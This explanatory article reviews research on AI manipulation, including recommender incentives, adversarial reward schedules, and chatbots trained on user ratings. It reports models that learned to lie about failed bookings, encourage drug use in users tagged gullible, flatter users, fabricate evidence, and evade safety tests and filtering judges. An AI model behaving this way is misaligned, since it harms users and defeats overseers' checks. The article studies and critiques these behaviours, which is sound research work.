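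Kasirzadeh and Evans also built a toy simulation in which such an incentive leads to a plan. They programmed simulated users to become more attached to their own side after seeing material from the other side. A system then made 30 recommendations to each user from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what left-wing users liked, then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. This strengthened their preference for left-wing articles, so the system got more clicks when it recommended those afterwards. It learned to exploit polarisation with every user except the centrist. Because Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarisation in by hand, the simulation is evidence that a standard algorithm can find such a plan where one exists, but not that real readers would respond the same way.

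### Long and short horizons

Shortening a system's horizon, the number of steps over which it adds up its rewards, is a possible remedy with mixed effects. A system with a horizon of two would have no reason to convert Bob, but Carroll and colleagues find that the horizon affects the incentive to influence people in three ways, and a shorter horizon can also strengthen that incentive.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, because some, such as getting a person addicted to an app, take many steps. It also makes influence more worthwhile when the system's reward falls at first and rises later, as with Bob. But a longer horizon can also let the system account for drawbacks that appear later. Clickbait gets a click today but disappoints readers, who click less later. A system with a horizon of one step will always choose clickbait, whereas a system that counts next month's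 clicks may learn to avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

No time horizon is safe in general. Extending the horizon removes the incentive for clickbait only because disappointed readers eventually click less. Influence that leaves people content or dependent does not reduce later clicks, so a longer horizon does not remove the incentive for it.

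### Judging influence when preferences change

Suppose Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Some months later, she tells it to ignore that and order a burger. It isn't obvious which request the assistant should follow. The problem gets worse if the assistant can affect what she wants. Carroll and colleagues imagine an assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, that learns to soothe her worries about her health because this works better than pressing her to eat vegetables. Alice ends up happy with the arrangement, though she would earlier have been horrified by it.

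A system that only tries to learn what people like can still influence them. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, point out that preferences and behaviour affect each other. As the system learns someone's preferences, it changes what it shows her, which changes what she does and, in time, what she prefers.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgment should count and find a flaw in each:

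| What the system tries to satisfy | Main flaw |
|---|---|
| The preferences the person has at each moment | Rewards changing them to ones that are easier to satisfy |
| Her preferences at the end | Permits any influence that she ends up approving of |
| Her preferences at the start | Can lock in early views, or make her later self miserable |
| The preferences she would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping her to do better than that, and can still reward influence |
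| Her preferences at each moment, with a ban on altering their natural course | Often permits nothing except inaction |
| Her preferences at each moment, looking one step ahead | Can still reward clickbait, and makes the system less useful |
| One set of preferences that somebody has judged correct | Somebody has to make that judgment, and the system may still push her away from them |
| All the preferences she could come to have, each of which must rate the system at least as highly as inaction | Often permits nothing except inaction |

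The third rule can leave people in lives they hate, although it sounds the safest because a system that ignores later preferences seems to have no reason to change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes. The second rule, asking for approval at the end, resembles training language models on ratings that people give after reading the answers. Such training can reward a model for flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or leaving out awkward information, as long as the rater is pleased.

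The last rule in the table is the most cautious, and Carroll and colleagues proposed it themselves. It allows influence only when every version of the person would agree that it is at least as good as inaction. They acknowledge that this will often rule out everything except inaction, and *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the same point. The rule also needs a clear definition of "inaction", which is difficult for a social media feed. It could mean showing posts in chronological order, showing them at random or having no feed at all.

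More mathematics is unlikely to solve this. If Bob's example kept the same numbers but replaced the conspiracy theories with piano lessons, which a child hates at first and later treasures, the formal problem would be identical, but many people would approve of the influence. The two cases differ in whether the change in preferences was legitimate, and the model doesn't represent legitimacy. Still, the lack of a perfect rule doesn't make every influence equally doubtful. Most people can tell a piano teacher's influence from a cult recruiter's, and parents and teachers manage without such a rule.

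### Four axes and a hard case

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four axes on which definitions of manipulation differ: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Whether a system counts as manipulative can depend on which definition is used.

The operator of a meditation app trains its cancellation assistant to raise the share of subscribers who stay. After thousands of conversations, the assistant starts telling some people, truthfully, that it has already prepared next week's sessions for them. They feel guilty, and more of them stay. Training has made such sentences more likely in the kind of conversation where they kept subscribers, even though nothing inside the system represents guilt.

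There is clearly an incentive to send the message, because it affects how people feel, their feelings affect whether they stay, and the system's reward depends on their staying. That causal path exists whether or not the system represents any part of it. But an investigator who examined the model for a plan to make people feel guilty might find nothing recognisable, since, as Carroll and colleagues warn, an AI system may not divide the world into the categories that people use. A language model can also learn guilt trips by imitating the human writing in its training data, so an investigator would have to look at the whole training process as well as the objective.

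The meditation app's influence is only partly covert. The subscriber reads the message, feels guilty and may know why. She probably doesn't know that the system selected the sentence because people like her cancel less often after reading it. Carroll and colleagues admit that it is unclear which of these kinds of ignorance should count. They still think manipulation probably has to be covert, because someone who is aware of the influence is either being persuaded, if she assents, or coerced, if she doesn't. This argument doesn't fit the app, because a subscriber can resent the message and still be free to cancel, in which case she hasn't been coerced.

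Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, the message harms a subscriber if she would have been better off without it. It therefore harms someone who pays for another year and never opens the app, but not someone who goes back to meditating and sleeps better. If playing on people's guilt is a harm in itself, though, the message harms both.

### Whether manipulation requires intent

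Intent is the most disputed of the four axes. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional. Requiring intent is useful because it separates accidents from a consistent pattern. For example, a system that is still exploring might send a guilt-inducing message once, at random, and never again. Calling that manipulation seems too harsh, even if the message was covert, harmful and profitable.

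It is hard to decide what counts as intent in software. Under a definition by Hal Ashton, which Carroll and colleagues report, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result when it happens, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The meditation app's assistant can observe whether a subscriber stays, and may well predict it, so it could count as intending to keep her. But it can neither observe nor foresee her guilt, so under this definition it does not intend to make her feel guilty. If manipulation requires an intention to influence someone's emotions, the assistant hasn't manipulated anybody.

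Several writers have tried to avoid that conclusion. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only intend to achieve an aim and be reckless about the means. This fits the operator better than the assistant, because recklessness normally involves some awareness of a risk. Franklin and colleagues favour a purely behavioural notion of intent, which requires only that the system act as if it were planning, whatever computation produces the behaviour. An advantage of this notion is that an investigator can test for it, by putting the assistant in a setting where guilt-inducing messages no longer keep people subscribed and seeing whether further training makes it switch to something that does. If it switches, the guilt-inducing messages were serving the objective; if not, it may only be repeating a habit from its training data.

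A more radical reply is to drop the requirement, since the message impairs the subscriber's reasoning equally, whatever produced it. The broad working definition of manipulation allows this because it leaves intent open. Under that definition, the message would be manipulative if the guilt is out of proportion to anything she has done, and the random message would be excluded as a single accident rather than a policy.

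Operators have reason to favour a definition of manipulation that requires intent, because they can more easily deny intent when a system writes the messages. Krook includes deniability in the definition of manipulation, along with intention and incentive. A company that writes a guilt trip itself has to hide the fact, but one that trains a system on retention can truthfully say that it never asked for one. Once its staff have read the messages and seen their effects, however, leaving them in place is a deliberate decision. Carroll and colleagues insist that talking about a system's intent doesn't relieve its designers of responsibility.

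### Why an incentive does not show ability

All of these arguments face the objection that a reward for influencing people doesn't make a system able to do it. Training may have too little data, stop too early or settle on a policy that is merely good enough. Kasirzadeh and Evans call manipulation "learnable" if the system has both the means and a reason to change the user. They say the system "exploits" it only if its recommendations differ from those the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. Nobody can run that comparison on a live platform, because no such world exists to train the system in.

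People may also be hard to influence. The small average effects in nudge trials suggest that most messages change most people's behaviour only a little, and changing what people want is presumably harder than getting them to tick a box. If influence is difficult or unreliable, a system's best policy may be to give people what they already like. The difficulty reduces the system's incentive to change people as well as its ability to do so, since it gains nothing from attempting a change it can't bring about.

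The objection is a good reason not to treat a diagram or a proof as evidence that a particular product manipulates its users. It is weaker for future systems, because some of the obstacles, such as limited data and weak models, shrink as the technology improves. A system also does not always have to plan ahead itself to influence people. Carroll and colleagues point out that engineers repeatedly retrain and adjust their systems. If the engineers keep whichever version earns the most over a year, they may select for slow forms of influence that the software could not have planned, because it only predicted the next click.

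## Experiments in which an algorithm arranges rewards to steer people

Several research groups have let an algorithm decide what happens after each of a person's choices, to test whether it can influence people when rewarded for doing so. The researchers picked the behaviour to encourage, so the results show how well software can steer people when that is its objective, but not whether a system with another objective would start steering them.

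### Practising on a model of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built an "adversary", a program that learns to steer people towards a choice fixed in advance. In their main task, a person chooses 100 times between two squares on a screen. After each choice she sees either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face, worth nothing. Before each choice, the adversary assigns a reward to the left square, the right square, both or neither. Its goal is to get her to choose one of the squares, the target, as often as possible.

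Dezfouli and colleagues required the adversary to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the 100 trials, so it could not reward the target every time and the other square never. Someone who chose the same square on every trial would earn 25 cents, whichever square it was. The adversary could only control when the rewards appeared.

They built and tested it in three steps:

1. They trained a neural network to imitate people, using records of 484 people who had done the task without an adversary. The network learned to predict a person's next choice from her earlier choices and rewards, which it summarised in a handful of numbers that it updated after every trial.
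2. They trained the adversary by reinforcement learning, with the network standing in for a person. The adversary earned a point each time the network chose the target. Practising on real people would have been too slow and would have needed far too many of them.
3. They ran the adversary on 157 new people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The network no longer made any choices, but it kept track of each person's choices and passed its summary to the adversary, which then set the next rewards.

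The new participants chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. The adversary had done better in simulation, where the network chose the target 76.4% of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people in the test may have differed from those in the training data. Another possible reason is that the adversary created situations that were rare in the original records, so the network's predictions for them would be less reliable.

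The adversary's objective was a count of target choices, much like a shop's count of insurance sales. The adversary learned to hide rewards and build a habit because those tactics raised the count, although the objective didn't specify them.

### How the adversary hid rewards

The adversary put rewards behind the target square when the person was likely to choose it, and behind the other square when she was unlikely to choose that one. She therefore collected many of the target's rewards and missed many of the other square's.

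Suppose that each square carries five rewards over 20 trials, and that a person chooses the target 14 times and the other square six times. If she finds all five of the target's rewards but only one of the other square's, she has been rewarded on 36% of her target choices and 17% of her other choices. Her preference for the target looks sensible given what she has seen, although both squares carried the same number of rewards. She can't tell that they did, because the task never reveals what was behind the square she didn't choose.

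To see how the adversary did this, Dezfouli and colleagues ran it against the network again and examined individual sessions. In one, the adversary began with an unbroken run of rewards on the target. Once the network was choosing the target steadily, the adversary used up the other square's rewards on trials when they would go unnoticed. It also began rewarding the target only some of the time, which saved rewards for later without weakening the preference much. When the network chose the other square, the adversary briefly made the target's rewards more frequent. In another session, the network tended to return to the target right after an unrewarded choice of the other square, and the adversary learned to put a reward behind the other square on that next trial.

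Whether this is manipulation depends on the definition. It fits Susser and colleagues' account well, because the influence was hidden and exploited the fact that people see only the results of their own choices. It fits less well with the idea that manipulation impairs reasoning, because the participants may have reasoned soundly from a misleading sample. In that case, the adversary was closer to a salesman who shows only the favourable reviews.

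### An error task and a trust game

Dezfouli and colleagues used the same method on two other tasks. In one, people had to press the space bar when they saw a common symbol, such as an orange circle, and do nothing when they saw a rare one, such as a blue triangle. The adversary could change the order of the 350 symbols but not the number of each kind. People made about 23% more errors with its order than with a random one (an average of 11.7 compared with 9.5). This adversary received no information about the person, so the extra errors did not depend on personalisation. It put more of the rare symbols towards the end, when people were more likely to slip, but still spread them out, since a cluster would have kept people alert. The analysis excluded the least attentive people, those who made 32 or more errors.

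The other task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a person received 20 units and could send some of them to a partner. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the partner decided how much to return. The adversary played the partner, after training on a model of how 232 people had played with a partner who repaid at random.

One version of the adversary had the objective of earning as much as possible. It repaid generously in the early rounds, cut its repayments sharply once people were sending more, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner who repaid at random. As in the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, accepting a loss early led to a larger gain later.

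Another version's objective was to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. If a person sends 10 of her 20 units, the partner gets 30, and returning 10 leaves them with 20 each. If she sends only 4, she still has 16 while the partner has 12, so no repayment can make them equal. The fair adversary therefore also repaid generously at first to encourage people to send more, and it ended with a smaller gap in earnings than either the random partner or the profit-seeking adversary. It steered people just as the profit-seeking adversary did, but towards an outcome that most people would find easier to defend.

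Other researchers have used this method for public-spirited goals. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, trained networks to imitate the players of a game about a shared resource, then trained an allocator to raise the players' total return. With real players, the allocator encouraged contributions that sustained the resource. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, the allocator's objective was to win the players' votes. That paper also notes that the results of the final test can be fed back into the first step to improve both the imitation players and the allocator. A company with a steady supply of customers could repeat that cycle indefinitely.

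### What happens when the model is wrong

An adversary's tactics may work well only on the kind of learner it was trained against. Dezfouli and colleagues trained a second adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each option and usually picks the option with the higher estimate. This adversary got the Q-learning program to choose the target 73.4% of the time, but got the network that imitated people to choose it only 58.1% of the time. The adversary trained on the human data got the Q-learning program to choose the target only 55.2% of the time.

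These mismatched tests used only simulated learners, so they do not show that a badly fitted adversary would fail on people by the same margin. They do suggest that the 70% result depended on a good model of human choices, and they give little sign of a single strategy that works on anything that learns from rewards.

### The Choice Engineering Competition

Dezfouli and colleagues took their two-square task and their human data from a competition. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) invited researchers to design the reward schedule that would most strongly bias people towards one of two options, with the same limit of 25 rewards per option over 100 trials. The competition was meant to test whether "choice engineers", who use mathematical models of how people choose, would beat "choice architects", who rely on psychological principles and intuition.

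One track used fixed schedules, which set out all the rewards in advance and are the same for everyone. The other track used adaptive schedules, which are programs that set the next trial's rewards according to what the person has done so far. Even the fixed track allowed about 6 × 10⁴⁶ schedules, far too many to test on people, but a designer with an accurate model of how people choose can search for the best schedule on a computer.

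Dan and Loewenstein illustrated this with a simulated Q-learner. A simple intuitive schedule, with all the target's rewards at the start and all the other option's at the end, led it to choose the target 55% of the time. They then tried schedules optimised for Q-learning and schedules optimised for CATIE, a different model of human choice:

| Type of schedule | Optimised for Q-learning (right model) | Optimised for CATIE (wrong model) |
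|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 64% | 53% |
| Adaptive | 70% | 52% |

Adapting the schedule to the learner added six points, but only when the model was right. Both schedules built on the wrong model did slightly worse than the intuitive one.

Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, reported that choice engineering was the most successful approach. According to Technion UK's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the winning schedule used a model called CATIE ("contingent average, trend, inertia and exploration") and clearly beat those based on Q-learning or on intuition alone. At least for this purpose, people resembled CATIE more than Q-learning. CATIE combines several habits, including judging an option by the rewards it gave in similar circumstances, following recent trends, repeating the last choice and occasionally trying something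 else.

That result applies more to the fixed schedules than to the competition as a whole. The strongest entry was an adaptive program called RaCaS ("regularity as carrot and stick"), which its designers built by hand from a hunch about psychology. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) reports that people facing RaCaS chose the target 69.8% of the time. The competition had 3,521 participants, of whom 262 faced one of two nearly identical versions of RaCaS. The versions scored 70.4% and 69.2%, and both beat every other entry. Their lead over the best fixed schedule implies that the schedule averaged about 65%.

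### How RaCaS works

The idea came from informal tests in the laboratory. *Behind RaCaS*, an account of the project by one of its designers, describes colleagues who clicked through hundreds of trials and kept saying that they had worked out the logic. The designers guessed that people enjoy finding a pattern and will stay with an option that seems to have one.

RaCaS rewards presses of the target option in a regular pattern. It first rewards every second press, then every third from trial 12, every fourth from trial 26 and every fifth from trial 41, after which the gaps shorten again. The pattern changes just slowly enough for people to notice each change and want to confirm it. If someone tries the other option, the pattern stops and resumes only when they commit to the target again. After ten unrewarded presses in a row, the program switches to an easier pattern to draw them back to the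 target.

The pattern also lets RaCaS hide the other option's rewards. Someone who has learned that every fourth press is rewarded will almost certainly press the target on the fourth, so the program can put a reward behind the other option on that trial. It leaves any remaining rewards for the end of the session, when people who are still following the pattern are unlikely to find them.

This cost the participants a little money. They earned about 25 cents in rewards, no more than they would have by pressing at random, while people facing the other schedules averaged at least 28 cents. Among those who faced RaCaS, the people who divided their choices most evenly earned 28 cents and the rest earned 24.6.

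The success of RaCaS is weaker evidence for the hunch behind it, because the program combines a regular pattern with well-hidden rewards and constant adjustment to the person, and the competition did not test these features separately. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that people may have liked the predictability, the feeling of control or the lower risk. A better test would compare RaCaS with a program that hid rewards equally well but gave rewards on the target at irregular intervals.

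### Theory, hunches and data

Adapting to the person seems to have helped. RaCaS beat the best fixed schedule by roughly five points, similar to the six-point gain in Dan and Loewenstein's simulation. The designers of RaCaS also entered fixed schedules, the best of which reached about 64%. This comparison is useful because it holds the designers constant, although their fixed schedules relied on different psychological ideas, such as the strength of first impressions.

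The evidence that models beat intuition is less convincing. The fixed schedule that reached 64% was also intuitive, and its result was not significantly different from that of the winning CATIE schedule. RaCaS did about as well as the learned adversary, with 69.8% against 70%, but Dezfouli and colleagues tested their adversary on a separate group of 157 people, so these figures cannot show which method is better. Both studies recruited through Mechanical Turk and paid 40 cents plus a cent per reward, but the samples may still have differed.

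The learned adversary also matters because it required no psychological theory. The designers of RaCaS needed an insight into what attracts people, and the winners of the fixed track needed a model that psychologists had spent years developing. Dezfouli and colleagues instead used records of people doing the task, a general-purpose network and a target. Companies that record every click have far more data than Dezfouli and colleagues used.

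In one later experiment, the learned model did better than the psychological one. In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), 25 teams of three students answered trivia questions with help from an AI assistant. In each of 25 rounds, the team divided points among its members and the assistant according to how much it trusted each of them, and scored the points it had given to whoever was right. The assistant was correct 75% of the time for ten rounds. In the other 15, it chose when to lie by predicting how each lie would affect the team's trust. When it lied, it supported the wrong answer of the team member with the best record so far.

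The attack significantly lowered the teams' scores when a neural network made the predictions, but the drop was not statistically significant with a psychological model taken from research on trust (p = 0.12). However, only 12 or 13 teams faced each version, and the two attackers also differed in their objectives and in how far ahead they planned. No group had an assistant that lied at random, so some of the harm may have come from the assistant being wrong more often. A later version of *Learning to Lie* notes that the psychological model was not much worse than the network at predicting trust.

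The teams learned to distrust the assistant only after they had lost points to its false answers. Musaffar and colleagues also gave the records of the games to four language models, which lost points to the false answers too. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (2025) adapts the two-option task and the trust game to test language models instead of people. Such tests will matter more as people let AI systems buy things for them, because a seller's software could then steer the buyer's software.

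### Detecting a manipulative reward schedule

A participant in these experiments sees only a series of rewards that looks like luck. An auditor with the full schedule could compare the timing of the rewards with the choices the person was about to make, but companies seldom publish such records. *Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 paper by George, Iyer and colleagues, proposes looking for traces of this steering in the person's behaviour instead.

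George and colleagues' method fits a very small neural network, with only four internal units, to a person's choices. The auditor then calculates where the person's preference would settle if the same event kept happening, such as choosing one option and getting no reward. This point is called an attractor. For unrewarded choices, it was −0.24 without an adversary and +1.11 with one. If these are log-odds, they correspond to choosing the option about 44% and 75% of the time. Going unrewarded normally puts people off an option slightly, but under the adversary they kept choosing it.

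George and colleagues suggest that auditors calculate this number for each user and flag anyone whose number drifts outside the normal range. They found that a person's attractor beforehand predicted their susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60, which accounts for a little over a third of the variation in susceptibility between people. About 36% of people resisted the adversary, and they had been close to indifferent at the start.

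This is a promising laboratory method, partly because the network is small enough to inspect. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* found that networks with one to four units predicted individual choices better than classical models across six tasks. But even with information from other participants, the networks relied on a few hundred trials per person, and few shoppers make the same choice hundreds of times. Auditors would also need records from people who were not being steered, which may be hard to find on a platform that optimises everything it shows.

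The method flags users who respond unusually to rewards, but an auditor would still have to find out whether manipulation was the cause. Someone might keep returning to a café after several bad coffees because she likes the owner. The prediction of susceptibility is also as useful to a manipulator as to a regulator, since it identifies the people most worth targeting.

### Two buttons and one cent

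The two options in these experiments differed only in their rewards, so participants had no other reason to prefer either. Getting an indifferent person to choose an option 70% of the time instead of 50% is probably much easier than getting someone to buy an insurance policy they dislike. Missing a reward also cost only one cent, so a person who suspected a pattern on one side had little reason to investigate the other. A bigger prize might have made people explore more, which would have exposed some of the hidden rewards.

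For the same reasons, these effects can't be compared with the small average effects of ordinary nudges. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report d = 1.16 for RaCaS, but this measures how far people's choices over 100 trials departed from an even split, not the difference between a nudged group and an untreated one. It implies a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points, so many people's choices stayed close to an even split. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues consider 69.8% a lower bound on what such a program could achieve, because they chose many of its settings arbitrarily. That may be true for this task, but they also accept that the effect could shrink outside the laboratory.

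The algorithms had unusually complete control because they decided the outcome of every choice, and participants learned it immediately and had no alternative to turn to. An online shop can time its discounts, but it cannot control whether the shoes fit or stop a customer from looking at another site. Mobile games that give out prizes and apps that pay bonuses to delivery riders are closer to the experimental conditions. Musaffar and colleagues make a similar point about their own attack, which needs immediate information about who was right. They think it would be largely ineffective in the real world.

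Each person also took part in only one short session, so the experiments did not test the effects of longer exposure. People who faced RaCaS every day for a month might get bored, compare experiences or learn to check the other button, or they might form a habit that outlasted the rewards. The algorithms also could not talk to participants and had only a few possible moves on each trial, far fewer than a system that talks to people.

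## Training experiments with simulated users

In the experiments with reward schedules, researchers told the algorithm which choice to bring about. A chatbot usually has a vaguer objective, such as getting a good rating, which it can often achieve by being helpful. Several groups have trained language models on such objectives to see whether manipulation appears when nobody requests it. The users in this training were simulated by other language models, which played a person and responded to what the trained model wrote. Some of the conversations could have harmed real people.

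### A chatbot trained on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that its developer had already trained to behave safely. They then repeated a loop of four steps:

1. The chatbot held 160 conversations in each environment.
2. Another language model, playing the user, rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10.
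3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down.
4. Training made replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely. The updated chatbot then began the next round.

Companies have good reason to train on such ratings, which users provide for free, and OpenAI did so for a 2025 update to GPT-4o that it soon withdrew. Williams and colleagues chose four settings in which they expected trouble:

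- In therapy talk, the user has a problem such as drinking or gambling and wants the chatbot's blessing to carry on.
- In booking, the user asks for a flight, hotel, restaurant table or event ticket. The booking tool always fails, and the user can't see the error message.
- In advice, the user is wondering whether to try something harmful for the first time. Simulated users who try it have a good experience, which improves their later ratings.
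- In politics, the user asks a question that reveals their own opinion.

Before training, the chatbot's behaviour was almost entirely acceptable, except in some of the advice conversations. Within a few rounds of training, it had learned harmful behaviour in all four settings. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. The trained chatbot described this as a temporary loan and suggested how to keep anyone from noticing. In the advice setting, it left out the drawbacks of harmful actions, and more users took those actions. In political conversations, it agreed with users however extreme their views were.

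Simulated users trying to make a booking gave low ratings when the chatbot admitted an error, so it learned to avoid admitting one. Sometimes it falsely told them that the booking had gone through, and sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. It also learned to keep asking for details as if it had never tried to book. The ratings gave the chatbot an incentive to control what users believed, even though nobody had rewarded lying as such.

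### Finding the exploitable 2%

In those experiments, every user rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues call such users "gameable", and acknowledge that many people who talk to a therapist would prefer to hear a difficult truth. They therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. The chatbot received notes on each user that described the gameable ones as gullible or dependent on it and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else.

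Two conversations with the same fictional man show the difference clearly. He owns a restaurant, has been off methamphetamine for three days and can barely stay awake at work. In one conversation, a chatbot trained with 10% gameable users has notes that he depends too much on its guidance, and it tells him to take the drug. In the other, the same chatbot has notes that he is willing to look at what addiction has done to his family, and it praises him for staying clean and challenges his belief that he needs the drug for his job.

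Notes that call a user gullible make gameable users fairly easy to identify, so Williams and colleagues also tried weaker clues, with half the users gameable. In one version, the only clue was the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned to exploit the red group faster than it had learned to exploit users described as gullible, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more cautious. In another version, the two groups sent identical opening messages, so the chatbot had to tell them apart during the conversation. It gave harmful replies to 75% of gameable users and, by mistake, to 20% of the others.

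### Why standard tests missed the change

Williams and colleagues gave the trained chatbots two public tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and one of toxic language. The scores often barely changed, and the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model.

These tests contain quiz questions, requests for feedback on poems and arguments, and half-finished sentences. None resembles a dependent user's request for permission to gamble, so they don't trigger the learned behaviour. A developer could instead use another language model to judge conversations like those used in training. This worked when the harm was obvious, but the judge often missed subtle nudges in the booking and advice settings. Outsiders would find this check hard to run because they seldom have the training conversations.

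Asking the chatbot to explain its reasoning didn't help much either. When Williams and colleagues had it write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They call this "motivated reasoning", after the human habit of finding arguments for what one already wants to do. In some cases the chatbot openly discussed influencing the user. This looks like evidence of intent, but they don't draw a firm conclusion about it because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

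### Extra safety training and a filtering judge

Williams and colleagues tested one possible remedy by mixing published examples of good and bad replies into every round of training. In one case, these examples made up 75% of the training data. They did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, but they improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. A developer who relied on those tests would therefore have thought the chatbot safer than it was.

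The other remedy was to filter the conversations before each update. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, removed any it classified as harmful, regardless of the user's rating. Williams and colleagues tried four versions, including one with a written list of principles and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every case.

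Filtering conversations with the judge failed in two ways. In the therapy and politics conversations, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful ones, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that passed. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. The judge was less likely to catch this, even though Williams and colleagues had told the judge that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive. Users may also never find out why they were talked out of a trip, whereas they would discover a false confirmation when they reached the airport.

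### Competing for buyers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied objectives that a business or campaign might use. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for real products, speeches for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, the model wrote two versions, 20 simulated people chose between them, and training reinforced the version most of them preferred. In the more elaborate of two training methods, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou always instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material.

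The trained models usually beat their original versions, though by modest margins. A separate model, GPT-4o, then checked about a thousand new messages of each type for problems. The table gives the share it flagged before and after the more elaborate training, with the relative change in brackets.

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% to 1.27% (+40%) | 2.28% to 2.60% (+14%) |
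| Populist language in speeches | 26.69% to 29.87% (+12%) | 23.02% to 24.97% (+8%) |
| Disinformation in speeches | 5.70% to 7.23% (+27%) | 5.08% to 6.41% (+26%) |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% to 4.79% (+189%) | 7.78% to 5.53% (−29%) |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | 1.60% to 1.86% (+16%) | 0.98% to 1.37% (+40%) |

The relative figures make some tiny changes look large. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing reported in the paper's abstract is an increase from about 23 pitches in 1,024 to about 27. El and Zou averaged three runs of the check, and the whole increase comes from one of them, since the share was the same before and after training in the other two. The abstract pairs the 14% with a 6.3% gain in sales, but that gain came from the simpler training method, with which misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%.

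The increase in disinformation in Qwen's posts is much more convincing. It rose from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49, and the results were similar in all three runs. In one example, the source article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80. Disinformation in Llama's posts fell by more than a quarter, so competing for readers doesn't always make a model less accurate.

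The definitions of problematic behaviour are also debatable. The disinformation check covered only figures and other quantitative claims missing from the source, so it would flag a harmless statistic recalled from elsewhere and miss a false story without numbers. Phrases such as "take back" counted as populist language, which may be unwelcome in a speech but doesn't necessarily bypass anyone's reasoning.

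El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, which they described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by a short biography. Averaged over both models and both training methods, misrepresentation rose by 18% and populist language by 19%. Disinformation in speeches didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by about 6%. Some of the original increases therefore depended on the simulated audience.

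Thirty-eight people also compared some of the original Llama's sales pitches with the trained Llama's, for 49 products, and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost exactly the rate among simulated buyers. The reported significance calculation somewhat overstates the certainty because it treats all 925 choices as independent, although each person made about 24 of them.

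This is useful evidence that learning to please simulated buyers can carry over to people, at least in a survey where nobody spent money. It is weak evidence about deception, because if the 49 pitches were typical of the trained model, only one or two contained a misrepresentation, and the others must account for nearly all of the preference.

### Persuading a stubborn juror

A model that has several messages to change someone's mind can use more varied tactics. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. The trained model played the prosecutor and had three turns to convince a simulated juror, using only a fixed list of evidence. After each turn the juror gave a probability of conviction. The prosecutor's reward was the juror's final probability minus the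 starting one, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

Qwen3-4B raised a stubborn juror's probability, which began at 10%, by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 points after 100 training steps. Its fabricated claims rose over those steps from about one per trial to more than six. The model also misrepresented real evidence and pressed the juror directly to change its belief. Fabrication was less common in training against a neutral juror. The trained models also fabricated more when Wei and colleagues moved them to two other tasks, selling a house viewing and giving nutrition advice.

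Wei and colleagues classified the tactics used in 8,800 trials and compared their results, adjusting for how strong each case was. Fabrication, misrepresentation and pressure were among the tactics most strongly associated with larger changes in belief, but logical argument also did well. The reward didn't distinguish between these tactics, so training could favour whichever was easiest for the model to learn.

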